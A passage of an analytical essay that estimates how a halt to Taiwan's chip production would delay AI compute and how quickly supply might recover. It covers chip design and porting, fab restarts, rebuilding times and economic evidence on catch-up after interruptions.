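*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes thirteen steps in taking a chip from planning to volume production. Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design chips. The table groups the steps by what they need.

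| Stage | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | Engineers set targets for speed, power and area, and divide the chip into blocks | Engineers and computers |
| Logic design | They write code that describes how data moves through the chip | Engineers and computers |
| Verification | They simulate the code in millions of situations or prove parts of it correct | Engineers and computers |
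| Physical layout | Software turns the code into transistors and wires and checks them against the factory's rules | Engineers, computers and the factory's design kit |
| Tape-out and first silicon | The factory makes masks and the first wafers, in two to four months | A factory |
| Testing and correction | Engineers find faults and send revised designs back, at a few months per revision | Engineers and a factory |
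| Volume production | Wafers spend three to four months in the factory | A factory |

The whole sequence takes several years. Verification takes up roughly half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 per cent of the effort.

Software teams can start work before a chip is manufactured by loading its logic onto an emulator, an array of reprogrammable chips that runs the design at about 50 megahertz. That is far slower than the real chip but about a thousand times faster than simulation on an ordinary processor, and fast enough to start an operating system. Most of the software for a new chip could therefore be ready by the end of a two-year outage.

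Very few chip designs work well enough to sell the first time they are manufactured. Siemens found that 5 per cent of respondents who worked on custom chips reported success with first silicon in 2026, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives the historical figure as around 30 per cent, but Siemens changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, which makes the older comparison less reliable. Siemens also sells verification tools, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

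Revising a chip until it is ready for volume shipment can take years. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported at the time that Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor had gone through twelve versions without Intel fully approving it for volume shipment, and that Nvidia and AMD usually need a fraction of Intel's time. Cloud companies that design their own AI chips may do worse, since Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds that the decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among firms that used to buy their chips.

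### Why a layout belongs to one factory

The code from the logic stage describes what a chip does and could in principle go to any foundry. The physical layout is specific to one foundry because engineers build it from a process design kit, the package of files in which that foundry describes what its factory can make. The kit includes a library of ready-made circuits called standard cells (tens of thousands for TSMC's newest process), data on each cell's speed and power use at different temperatures and voltages, and a rulebook that can exceed 1,000 pages.

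A layout made for TSMC uses cells that Samsung and Intel don't have and would break their design rules. To move it, engineers have to restart the physical layout with a new cell library, placing, wiring and checking everything again. They also need new versions of blocks licensed from other firms, such as memory controllers. Licensed and other reused blocks make up 70 to 80 per cent of the logic in a typical large chip, and suppliers need several months to adapt the licensed ones to a new process.

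Lu Dai of the chip designer Qualcomm told the trade association SEMI in an interview that porting is labour-intensive and "not a small job". Firms rarely publish the cost of a port. According to Wong and colleagues, one set of masks for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and a complete new design costs hundreds of millions. A port needs at least the masks but reuses the architecture and most of the logic design, so its cost should fall between the two.

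Intel's 18A process gives a rough idea of how long a port would take. Intel shared an early design kit, the kind usually used to begin real design work, in March 2023. It released the final kit in July 2024 and launched its first 18A processors in January 2026, 34 months after the early kit and 18 months after the final one. A company leaving TSMC would have the final kit from the start, but Intel's own designers had already worked with the process for years when that kit was released, so 18 months is optimistic for an outsider. A port begun at the start of a two-year outage might just reach production before the outage ended, so companies would pay for one only if they expected a long outage.

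The ported chip would probably be somewhat slower as well. Nvidia, AMD and Apple work with TSMC on custom cells that improve their chips by as much as 15 per cent over the standard library, and they would lose that advantage until they developed new cells elsewhere. The first version of Intel's 18A also gave designers only three choices of threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on, while TSMC offers at least six. Having fewer choices makes it harder to combine high speed with low power loss. Intel has fixed this in a later version.

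### Where better chips come from

Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of a single Nvidia chip at running AI models rose about 5,000-fold. Slides published by the National Academies attribute the gain to five causes. Switching from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic contributed a factor of 32. Complex instructions, which start a block of matrix arithmetic at once, contributed a factor of 12.5. Better manufacturing processes contributed a factor of about 3. Larger chips and sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, contributed a factor of 2 each.

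On a log scale, manufacturing accounts for only 13 per cent of the total speedup. That figure probably understates the factories' contribution, because the extra arithmetic units needed room that smaller transistors provided. Engineers can still work on number formats and instructions during an outage, but the easy gains from formats are nearly gone. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at best double the speed once more, and only for models that still work at that precision.

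An earlier version of the same breakdown, in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), finds a 1,000-fold gain over the ten years up to Nvidia's H100, the generation before Blackwell. Comparing the two versions shows that Nvidia got the last fivefold gain by halving the number of bits, doubling the area of silicon and using a better process, which contributed about 1.2-fold. New instructions added nothing further. Designers working through an outage would need new ideas, and a chip with twice the silicon uses twice as much of a wafer.

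Memory could improve more than most other parts during an outage, because manufacturers outside Taiwan could keep developing it. It has grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. The chips would still need advanced packaging to use it. AMD's MI455X, for example, combines the latest memory with twelve logic dies (separate pieces of silicon) from two TSMC processes. Complicated packages can also go wrong. Intel's Ponte Vecchio, which joined 47 dies from five processes, came out years late and performed far below its original targets.

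### New processes and yield

Foundries develop a new manufacturing process together with its design kit. They can build the earliest versions of the kit from transistor simulations, but later versions need measurements from test wafers. To finish the kit, the foundry has to measure how its transistors behave under every combination of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation. Foundries also use data from customers' chips on the current process to develop the next one. With the fabs shut, TSMC's research staff in Taiwan could run simulations but not check them against measurements, so the outage would probably delay the next process by at least as long as it lasted. Samsung and Intel could continue developing their own processes.

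Yield learning would stop too. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple textbook formula puts it at

*yield = e^(−D × A)*

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. The largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 8.6 square centimetres. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, only 8 per cent of such chips would be perfect, but at 0.1 the share rises to 42 per cent. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, the same improvement raises yield only from 74 to 90 per cent. AI chips, which are very large, therefore depend heavily on yield learning. Nvidia softens the problem by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest of the chip.

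Foundries reduce *D* by trial and error. Engineers test the finished chips, trace each fault to a particular circuit, change something in the factory and see whether the next wafers are better. During an outage they could still study old chips and records, but they couldn't test changes on new wafers.

### Better chips against more chips

Better designs would matter more to a rebound if most of the normal growth in computing power came from better chips. Estimates of better chips' contribution differ, partly because they measure different things. The last column of the table gives shares on a log scale.

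| What grew | Total growth | From better chips | From more chips, money or power | Share from better chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year, 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times per chip | 1.6 times more chips | About 50% |
| Nvidia and Google chips sold, third quarter of 2023 to the same quarter of 2024 | 2.6 times | 1.05 times per chip | 2.5 times more chips | 5% |
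| All AI chips sold, per year, since 2023–24 | 2.5 times | 1.49 times per dollar | 1.7 times more money | 44% |
| Broadcom's TPUs, second to third quarter of 2026 | 2 times | 1.2 times per chip | 1.65 times more chips | 28% |
| OpenAI's computing power, per year, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 1.3 times per watt | 3 times more power | 21% |

The even split in the first row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which looked at 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Such machines use the best chips available. AI chips in general improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.28 a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38 in 16-bit.

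The second row is a new calculation from Epoch AI's sales records. The 5 per cent gain per chip is misleadingly low because in 2024 Nvidia sold many H20s, which it had weakened to comply with American export rules. Excluding chips made for China from both years, the average chip improved by 26 per cent, but the number sold still grew much faster, since nearly all of the year fell within a single generation of Nvidia chips.

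New chip generations make progress uneven. Epoch AI calculates that performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The average of 1.49 times a year, which also appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), excludes gains from smaller number formats. The Broadcom figures, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, show one such change of generation within a single quarter.

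Better chips have therefore supplied at most half of the growth, and usually less. Designs stored during an outage could recover part of that share, but factories would still have to produce the missing chips.

### What AI adds to chip design

AI could raise the value of the stored designs if it made engineers much more productive. Wong and colleagues explain that AI suits the early search among possible architectures because software can score each candidate on speed, power and area. Synopsys, one of the three main suppliers of design software, sells DSO.ai for this kind of search. Siemens found that engineers have also begun to use AI to write tests and look for the causes of faults.

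Few independent measurements exist of how much these tools improve a finished chip, and results across the industry show no obvious benefit yet. Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule, and success with first silicon had fallen by nearly two-thirds in two years. The tools may still be helping, since harder chip designs could be masking their benefit. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year and design productivity by only 20 per cent. At those rates, the effort needed per chip would rise by more than half in two years. AI would have to raise productivity growth to about 50 per cent a year to keep that effort constant.

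Faster design would also be less useful than usual during an outage. A company that finished a chip in one year instead of two would wait longer for a factory. It could spend the extra time on verification or on adapting the design to Samsung's or Intel's manufacturing process, and AI might help with both. It would still need a factory to find out how the chip behaved in silicon.

### The value of two years of designs

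At the rates measured by Pilz and colleagues, 1.38 to 1.6 times a year, a new chip would normally be 1.9 to 2.6 times as fast after two years. In the National Academies breakdown, better processes contribute a factor of about 1.2 every two years and larger chips about 1.1. Without those two contributions, the new chip would be roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. If new processes instead account for half of the normal improvement, it would be roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

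A reasonable guess is that two years of stored designs would give about 1.6 times as much computing power per chip, for the same area of silicon on the old process. A successful move to smaller number formats could add to that for some uses. Without the outage, the same designs would have reached customers along with a better process, so these gains would not come on top of the usual trend.

The gain would also arrive late. If first silicon takes two to four months, each revision takes three to four, and a design needs one or two revisions, volume production could begin only 5 to 12 months after the factory starts work on a new chip. Extra verification during the outage might save a revision, but emulators can't reproduce manufacturing defects or many electrical faults. A second new generation would be even riskier because its design would build on an untested first generation.

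Chips that were already in production would avoid this delay. If the halt began in January 2027, these would include Nvidia's Rubin, which started shipping in the second half of 2026. Test batches need few wafers, so a reopened factory could make Rubin chips in volume while engineers corrected Rubin's successor. The first new chips would use pre-outage designs, and the improvements designed during the outage would follow perhaps six months to a year later, probably with lower yields at first.

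## How chip manufacturing would come back

A reopened factory could make Rubin chips only if it had power, materials, working tools and people who knew how to run them. A fuel shortage might leave it without power for a few weeks, but in a war it could lose all four, and some would take years to replace.

### Restarting an undamaged fab

Even an undamaged fab can't go straight from a standstill to normal output. Its staff have to work through several steps:

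1. Restore steady electricity, purified water, gases and chemicals.
2. Clean the cleanrooms and filter the air until it is as free of dust as before.
3. Bring each tool back to its working temperature and vacuum, replace worn parts and recalibrate it.
4. Run test wafers through the whole process and compare the results with measurements from before the halt.
5. Start new wafers to replace any that the halt ruined.

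A shortage of materials alone could delay the restart. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and one missing input can stop production. A fab also needs spare parts and service engineers, many of them from foreign toolmakers. The most important toolmaker is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry, Yadav and Reason write that ASML's most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without somebody looking after them.

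Production itself then takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, according to CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. In normal times nobody notices this delay, because wafers at every stage are moving through the factory and finished chips come out every day. If a halt ruins all of those wafers, the factory has to fill the line again before anything comes out. So for a single fab:

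*gap in finished chips = length of halt + time to requalify + production time, if the unfinished wafers are lost*

The table uses five months for production and two months for requalification. The two months are a guess, and requalification would probably take less time after a short halt.

| Length of halt | Gap if the unfinished wafers survive | Gap if they are all lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |
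| 6 months | 8 months | 13 months |
| 24 months | 26 months | 31 months |

After a short halt, a fab can lose far more chips to the restart than to the halt itself. A few days' warning would help greatly, because the fab could stop feeding in new wafers and store unfinished ones at stages where it is safe to pause processing.

Individual fabs have recovered from sudden stops before. An earthquake shut two Micron memory fabs in Taiwan in December 2020, and a winter storm shut a Samsung fab in Texas two months later. Tom's Hardware reported that both stoppages caused shortages of particular parts, but the owners could get help from engineers and suppliers who were not dealing with the same emergency elsewhere. After an island-wide halt, TSMC would have to restart all its Taiwanese fabs at about the same time. If it restarted a sixth of its capacity each month, the first chips from new wafers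 would appear about seven months after supplies returned, and output would reach its old level after about a year.

### The Hormuz scare of 2026

Taiwan came close to a fuel shortage in March 2026, which shows one way a halt without damage might begin. The war between the United States, Israel and Iran had blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) out of the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that Taiwan imports about 97 per cent of its energy and gets 37 per cent of the fuel for its power grid from the Middle East. Taiwan had 11 days of LNG in reserve.

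The article's figures suggest a less immediate threat than its headline, which described Taiwan's chip industry as days away from being crippled. The authorities said they had secured oil and LNG for March, April and half of May, and were negotiating with the United States for June. If 37 per cent of the LNG had stopped arriving, an 11-day reserve could have filled the gap for about 30 days. A blockade of Taiwan itself would be much worse because it would stop all shipments. The reserve would then last 11 days at normal use, or longer if the government cut off other users to keep the fabs running.

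A halt that began like this would leave the tools and staff in place, and TSMC would see it coming. The company could shut down the fabs in an orderly way and restart them soon after the tankers returned. Repeated power cuts might do more harm than a planned shutdown, since each one could ruin wafers and force engineers to recalibrate tools.

The crisis also threatened supplies of helium, which fabs use for cooling, although Taiwan could buy it from the United States and Australia. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics expected that a helium shortage could lead chipmakers to favour AI chips over less profitable products. Chipmakers would have the same incentive after a halt, so AI chips could recover faster than chips for cars or games consoles.

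### Sabotage and missing engineers

Many of the ways a war could stop production fall between a fuel shortage and a bombing raid in severity. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper forecasting when AI will be able to do nearly all human work, lists many of them. Taiwan's government, TSMC's employees, or American or Chinese forces might sabotage the fabs. Someone might remotely disable the software that the tools need. A peaceful takeover, or just the fear of a war, might leave every existing fab running while companies stopped investing in new ones.

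Some of this damage would be much easier to reverse than the rest. A supplier could presumably switch disabled software back on within days, as long as somebody had maintained the tools. Physical sabotage would be harder to repair, though Yadav and Reason think Taiwan is more likely to damage selected equipment than to demolish whole fabs. Saboteurs could spoil photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, or contaminate the mirrors and lasers inside ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest features. A mask maker with the original files could make new masks fairly quickly. Replacing the mirrors and lasers in dozens of EUV machines would depend on ASML and its suppliers, who normally make such parts only as fast as new orders come in.

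Taiwan might also evacuate its most important engineers to Japan or South Korea. TSMC had about 73,000 staff when Yadav and Reason wrote, so the evacuation would probably cover only a small group with rare knowledge. Yadav and Reason doubt that all of them would return after a war, since some would have good jobs elsewhere by then. The fabs would be standing, but without the engineers who stayed abroad they would restart slowly and with poor yields.

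Even undamaged fabs might stay closed after the fighting ended. If China controlled them, ASML and other foreign suppliers might refuse to send parts and engineers, or their governments might forbid it. Taiwan's security chief, Chen Ming-tong, said in 2022 that China might capture the golden hen but would get no golden eggs. So the return of supply depends on who controls the island as well as on when the blockade ends.

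### Rebuilding destroyed fabs

An advanced fab costs more than 20 billion dollars and takes three to five years to become operational, according to IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain*. TSMC's first fab in Arizona fits that range, since construction began in 2021 and volume production in late 2024. But TSMC was operating normally in Taiwan during that time and could send engineers to Arizona to help.

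The supply of tools would probably keep builders from replacing all the fabs within three to five years, even though they can put up several at once. TSMC owns half of all ASML's machines, according to Yadav and Reason. If ASML had sold the same number of machines every year for ten years, half of them would equal five years of its total output. If its sales had grown by 20 per cent a year instead, half would equal about three years of its latest output. This calculation is rough because some of TSMC's machines are outside Taiwan and new fabs wouldn't need to replace every old machine.

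The machines TSMC had ordered for Taiwan would become available, but Samsung, Intel and the memory makers would want them too. If only half of ASML's output went to replacing the machines lost in Taiwan, replacing them all would take six to ten years. ASML could expand only if its suppliers did too, and most of them have no reason to build factories for a temporary surge in orders.

Staff would be even harder to replace. In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?* (2022), Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, argued that without Taiwanese engineers a new American fab might be finished in three years but would not be running at capacity. Its staff would have to relearn methods that TSMC keeps secret, which he thought could leave the fab at least a decade behind. Hassan Khan, who was also interviewed, pointed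 out that TSMC can send its best engineers to a problem in Taiwan immediately, whereas sending them to Arizona takes two days and leaves them jet-lagged.

This may be too pessimistic about the engineers. The halt itself wouldn't kill or imprison them, and if many escaped, other companies would compete to hire them. Arizona also has more people who have run a TSMC process than it did in 2022. The pessimistic view is more convincing for a long war or an occupation that kept most of the engineers on the island.

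### Why factories elsewhere need Taiwan

Samsung and Intel would also have trouble if Taiwan's suppliers stopped. ChinaTalk describes several smaller parts of the supply chain, especially hard-to-make materials, as Taiwanese monopolies. In a forum discussion of the article, its author claimed that Samsung's and Intel's fabs could not make any chips without inputs from Taiwan, and that moving their production elsewhere would take years. Many of the factories making these inputs are near the fabs around Hsinchu, so an attack on either could easily hit both.

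If a chipmaking process needs 500 chemicals and 1 per cent of them come only from Taiwan, a shortage of any one of those five could stop the line, even if the other 495 were available. Recovery would then depend on how quickly other companies could make acceptable substitutes. A fab can hold some stock of a chemical that keeps well, and governments have been looking for bottlenecks like these since 2022. But the fab has to qualify any replacement before using it in volume, because a small impurity can lower yields.

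South Korea might not be a safe alternative. Tom's Hardware describes one semiconductor analyst's theory that a war over Taiwan would also put South Korean chipmakers out of action. A plan that counts on Samsung to replace TSMC does assume that shipping to and from Korea continues. According to the same article, Taiwan has 22 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity and South Korea has 28 per cent.

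### Capacity outside Taiwan to 2030

South Korea has the largest existing alternative to Taiwan's chip plants. In 2022 it made 31 per cent of logic chips on processes labelled below 10 nanometres, and Taiwan made the other 69 per cent, according to figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is above 90 per cent. But Samsung's production lines already have customers, and engineers would have to adapt any chip designed for TSMC to Samsung's process before Samsung could make it.

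Most of the new capacity is in the United States. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised $250 billion in credit to support them. TSMC has three overseas ventures, including one in the United States and one in Japan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025).

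| Site | Situation in 2026 | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | One fab producing and three under construction in June | Seven fabs in all, with land for at least five more |
| Packaging, Arizona | Most wafers that need advanced packaging still go to Asia | Amkor's plant in Peoria, and TSMC's own plant by 2029 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Two factories, costing about 45 billion dollars, with Tesla as first major customer | Chip production for Tesla and later customers |
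| Intel, Arizona and Ohio | Processors made on its 18A process on sale since January | A larger Arizona site and possibly a 100-billion-dollar campus in Ohio |
| Japan | TSMC's first fab, built for older kinds of chip | Leading-edge production by Rapidus, a government-backed start-up, from 2027 |

Jacobs reports that TSMC agreed to add the last four of its seven Arizona fabs by 2028. At the usual speed of construction, few of those could be producing in volume by then.

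The American projects are large, but they would add much less output than Taiwan produces. Jacobs expects the United States to have 10 per cent of world output in 2030, after American capacity grows by about 50 per cent. A third of that share would be new, or roughly 3.3 per cent of world output. Taiwan's share is 22 per cent, nearly seven times as much. Many of the new plants will make advanced chips, so they could do more for AI than this comparison suggests.

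The date of the outage therefore matters a good deal. In 2030 a rebuilding effort might start with several working fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, instead of the single fab it would have in January 2027. Those plants would still need chemicals and engineers from Taiwan, at least until their owners found substitutes.

### Three published estimates

The published estimates of the recovery differ so widely mainly because they measure different things.

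The lowest estimate is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links to the report behind this figure but doesn't name it or explain its method. A rival might plausibly need that long to match the technology TSMC had when it stopped, or to start making a chip designed for TSMC. Replacing TSMC's volume would take much longer, since a new fab takes at least three years. Rivals would find it easier to catch up if TSMC had stopped than if it were still improving. With its fabs running, TSMC should keep its lead until at least 2032, according to a Taiwanese research firm's forecast reported by Tom's Hardware.

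The middle estimate, "a handful of years", comes from a forum reply defending *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. It refers to the delay to transformative AI rather than the time needed to rebuild chip production. According to the reply, Nvidia would have to bid for space at Samsung, which would try to get out of earlier contracts. Engineers would have to adapt the designs, make masks and solve early yield problems, and then somebody would have to build new fabs to reach the old volume. The paper assumes other fabs would have no free capacity.

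A critic in the same discussion argued that this gave TSMC too much weight, because Samsung was only about one generation behind and had recently made some of Nvidia's graphics chips. This suggests that Samsung could eventually make good AI chips, but it would still need the factory space. The reply also assumed that Nvidia could not outbid Apple for scarce capacity, which is much less likely now that AI companies spend so heavily on chips.

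ChinaTalk gives the highest estimate, predicting that if war or an embargo destroyed Taiwan's chip industry, global production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, and fabs, tools and engineering knowledge would all take a long time to recover. The forum essay repeats the figure but applies it to microprocessors rather than to production in general. ChinaTalk gives no calculation for the 15 years.

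Losing Taiwan's fabs alone would not cause such a fall. It would leave 78 per cent of world capacity, and losing South Korea's fabs too would leave half, which is probably well above the output of the early 2000s. The prediction makes sense only if losing Taiwanese inputs also stopped a large share of the fabs elsewhere, and replacing those inputs took much longer than building fabs. AI chips are more exposed than chips in general because their designers depend heavily on TSMC.

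| Estimate | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for rivals to catch up with TSMC | Unclear, but it can't include rebuilding TSMC's full capacity |
| "A handful of years" | Delay to transformative AI | Other fabs exist but are full, and designs can move to them |
| Perhaps 15 years | Time that world chip output stays very low | Taiwan's fabs, suppliers and engineering knowledge are all lost |

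A reader of the forum essay objected that the 15-year estimate is out of date, since Arizona is now producing chips and governments have begun to address rare earth shortages. These are fair reasons to expect a shorter recovery, though Arizona's output is still too small to shorten it much. If the fabs were destroyed, the construction times and the calculation for ASML's machines suggest that replacing Taiwan's old capacity would take about five to ten years. It could take longer if most of the engineers were lost.

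### A step, a ramp or a slow rebuild

The table gives rough estimates for AI chips in four cases. Times for the first three are counted from the day supplies and foreign engineers can reach the fabs again. Times for destroyed fabs are counted from the start of the halt, because companies elsewhere would begin to replace them immediately.

| Case | First substantial supply | Return to the old yearly output | Shape |
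|---|---|---|---|
| Short halt, unfinished wafers saved | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 8 months | A step |
| Long halt, unfinished wafers lost | 5 to 9 months | About 1 year | A delayed, steep ramp |
| Sabotaged tools or missing engineers | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 years | A ramp |
| Destroyed fabs | About 2 years, from ported designs | 5 to 10 years, possibly longer | A slow rebuild |

A sudden return of supply is plausible only in the first two cases, where the fabs survive with their tools and staff. Even then, output would take several months to climb from almost nothing to its old level. At first the fabs could make no more wafers than before the halt, so computing power would rise faster only if they gave AI chips a larger share of those wafers or made better chips on them.

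After sabotage, chip production would recover gradually because engineers would repair the tools one by one and restart each production line when it was ready. Some fabs might lose only their masks and reopen within months, while others might wait years for new optics. If the missing engineers came back gradually, yields would probably rise gradually too.

Recovery would be most gradual if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed. The first extra chips would come from Samsung, Intel and TSMC's overseas sites, limited by how much capacity they could take from other customers. Larger amounts would follow as new fabs and packaging plants opened in different countries and worked through their early yield problems. Each opening would add only a small fraction of Taiwan's former output, and developers would know about it years in advance.

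## Catch-up to trend or permanent loss

Even after a fab returns to its old yearly output, the world has fewer chips than it would have had without the halt. That shortfall might close within a few years or never. The rebound argument holds only if it closes at least partly.

### Four possible outcomes

A logarithmic scale makes the outcomes easy to tell apart, because growth at a steady percentage rate looks like a straight line on it. Suppose a quantity such as the compute stock grew at a rate *g* before the outage, and call the straight line that continues at that rate the trend. At any later date,

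*gap = ln(trend level) − ln(actual level)*

*lag = gap / g*

The gap expresses the shortfall as a ratio, and the lag expresses it as time. A two-year lag means the world has only now reached the level the trend reached two years ago. A complete two-year freeze always produces a two-year lag, however fast the quantity was growing.

| Outcome | Growth after supply returns | What happens to a two-year lag |
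|---|---|---|
| Full catch-up | Faster than *g* until the gap closes | It falls to zero |
| Partial catch-up | Faster than *g* for a while, then *g* again | It shrinks, perhaps to one year, and stays there |
| Resumption | *g* | It stays at two years |
| Lower growth | Slower than *g* | It keeps getting longer |

If the stock grew 2.6-fold each year before the outage and only doubles each year afterwards, a two-year lag behind the earlier trend widens to 3.4 years after five years.

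Factories would struggle even to return the chip stock to its earlier growth rate. Their output was growing before the halt, so if they only repeated their last full year, the stock would grow about 1.6-fold in the first year instead of 2.6-fold. But the stock can catch up without all the missing chips being made. If output somehow returned to its own trend as soon as the fabs reopened, the stock would be at 67 per cent of trend after one year and 87 per cent after two, because new chips would soon outnumber the missing ones. The lasting damage comes mainly from factories that were not built during the outage.

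Algorithmic efficiency would tend to follow chip supply, because its long-run level in the ideas equation depends on the level of experiment compute. In the earlier case, efficiency had been tripling every year, both exponents are 1, and a two-year freeze still brings a 3.2-fold gain. If experiment compute then goes back to tripling every year, efficiency grows only 1.6-fold in the first year, because researchers have already found the ideas that were easy to reach with their old chips. Efficiency is a factor of 2.8 below trend when the fabs reopen, 5.2 a year later, and eventually almost nine, which is equivalent to the full two-year lag. If experiment compute caught up completely, efficiency would too, with some delay. A strong software feedback loop could change this result, but without one the outcome depends mostly on chips.

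### What economists have found about recoveries

Economists face the same question when a country comes out of a recession. A simple model of national output covers two of the outcomes:

*y(t) = a + g × t + u(t)*

*u(t) = ρ × u(t − 1) + new shocks*

Here *y* is the logarithm of output, *a + g × t* is the trend, and *u* is the deviation from it. If ρ (rho) is 0.5, half of a deviation remains after one year and a quarter remains after two years. Economists call such a series trend-stationary, and it eventually returns fully to trend. If ρ is exactly 1, the series has a unit root, so the deviation never shrinks and growth resumes from the lower level.

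The two cases are hard to tell apart in data. With ρ at 0.95, a country would have recovered only 40 per cent of its loss after ten years. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a 2023 survey by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews the long debate. In 1982 Nelson and Plosser tested 14 American series and couldn't reject a unit root in 13 of them, but their tests were also too weak to exclude a slow return to trend. Perron later rejected a unit root for American output after allowing for one-off breaks at the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock.

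Most of this early work used American data, and the United States seems to be unusual. Milton Friedman compared its economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board, which a recession plucks down and which then springs back. American unemployment behaves roughly like this, as Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019) argue in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*. Some studies find a similar bounce in American output, but Cerra and colleagues report that it is very small in other countries. They also cite a study of rich countries that found that more than two-thirds of recessions led to lower output or even lower growth.

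Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, found that after a recession, growth normally returns to its long-run rate without rising above it enough to bring output back to its old trend. In a sample of 190 countries, the lasting loss was about 5 per cent of output for balance-of-payments crises, 10 per cent for banking crises and 15 per cent when both happened together. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, criticised the statistical method behind these figures but, using a different one, still found a loss of around 10 per cent after banking crises, with little sign of recovery.

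Wars are closer to a Taiwan crisis, and the evidence on them is slightly more hopeful. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant one after financial crises or other political crises. Recoveries from financial crises have varied by country. Turkey returned to its old trend after its 2000 crisis. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 resumed their old growth rates without making up the loss, while Japan and Thailand grew more slowly after 1997.

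The size of these losses doesn't carry over to AI compute, because a 10 per cent loss sets an economy growing 2 per cent a year back about five years, but a stock of chips growing 2.6-fold a year only about six weeks. The causes of the losses are more informative. Cerra, Hakamada and Lama (2021) find that low investment during a financial crisis is the main reason for the permanent loss of output. Lasting damage to the workforce also plays a part, but *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) finds that it falls disproportionately on the least productive workers. Chip engineers and AI researchers are unlikely to be in that group, so low investment is the greater danger after an outage.

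### Two simple models of AI progress

The same disagreement appears in the debate about pausing AI. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of what happens when a leading laboratory stops increasing its training runs for a while. In one, the laboratory catches up to an underlying curve of progress when the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays later progress by two years. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

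He suggests some questions that would help narrow it down. One is how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if it had been trained with the same amount of compute in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, compute is almost all that matters, and a laboratory can catch up as soon as it has enough chips. If it would have been much weaker, GPT-4 also depended on things people learned after 2018, and it matters whether they could have learned them without training the models in between.

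Stein-Perlman thinks a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. AI progress also leads to further progress in other ways. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for larger runs. They also attract and retain researchers, speed up research, and draw users who generate data. Frightening capabilities could provoke restrictions that slow progress, but he judges that the feedback loops help progress overall. A pause interrupts them, which makes full catch-up less realistic than the simple model suggests.

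A chip outage would interrupt fewer of these loops than a ban on large training runs would. Laboratories could still sell access to their models, collect data and use AI in research, and the richest could enlarge their training runs for a time by taking chips from other uses. But they would miss the experience of training at scales that the outage put out of reach.

Stein-Perlman also says that overhang clearly doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, including making compute more expensive. An outage makes compute more expensive, but only until supply returns. He accepts that a rapid fall in the cost of compute could let laboratories scale up quickly, but sets that case aside because he is writing about laboratories that slow down and restart. So the essay is better evidence about what a laboratory could do with new chips than about whether an outage could produce a rebound.

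### The search for overhangs in other technologies

Historical cases might show how often a technology catches up after an interruption. In the AI Impacts study that found the land speed record case, Jeffrey Heninger searched 135 entries in a database of technologies, most of which track cost and output, and 21 case studies from an earlier investigation of sudden progress. He looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend line. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs explained the later growth.

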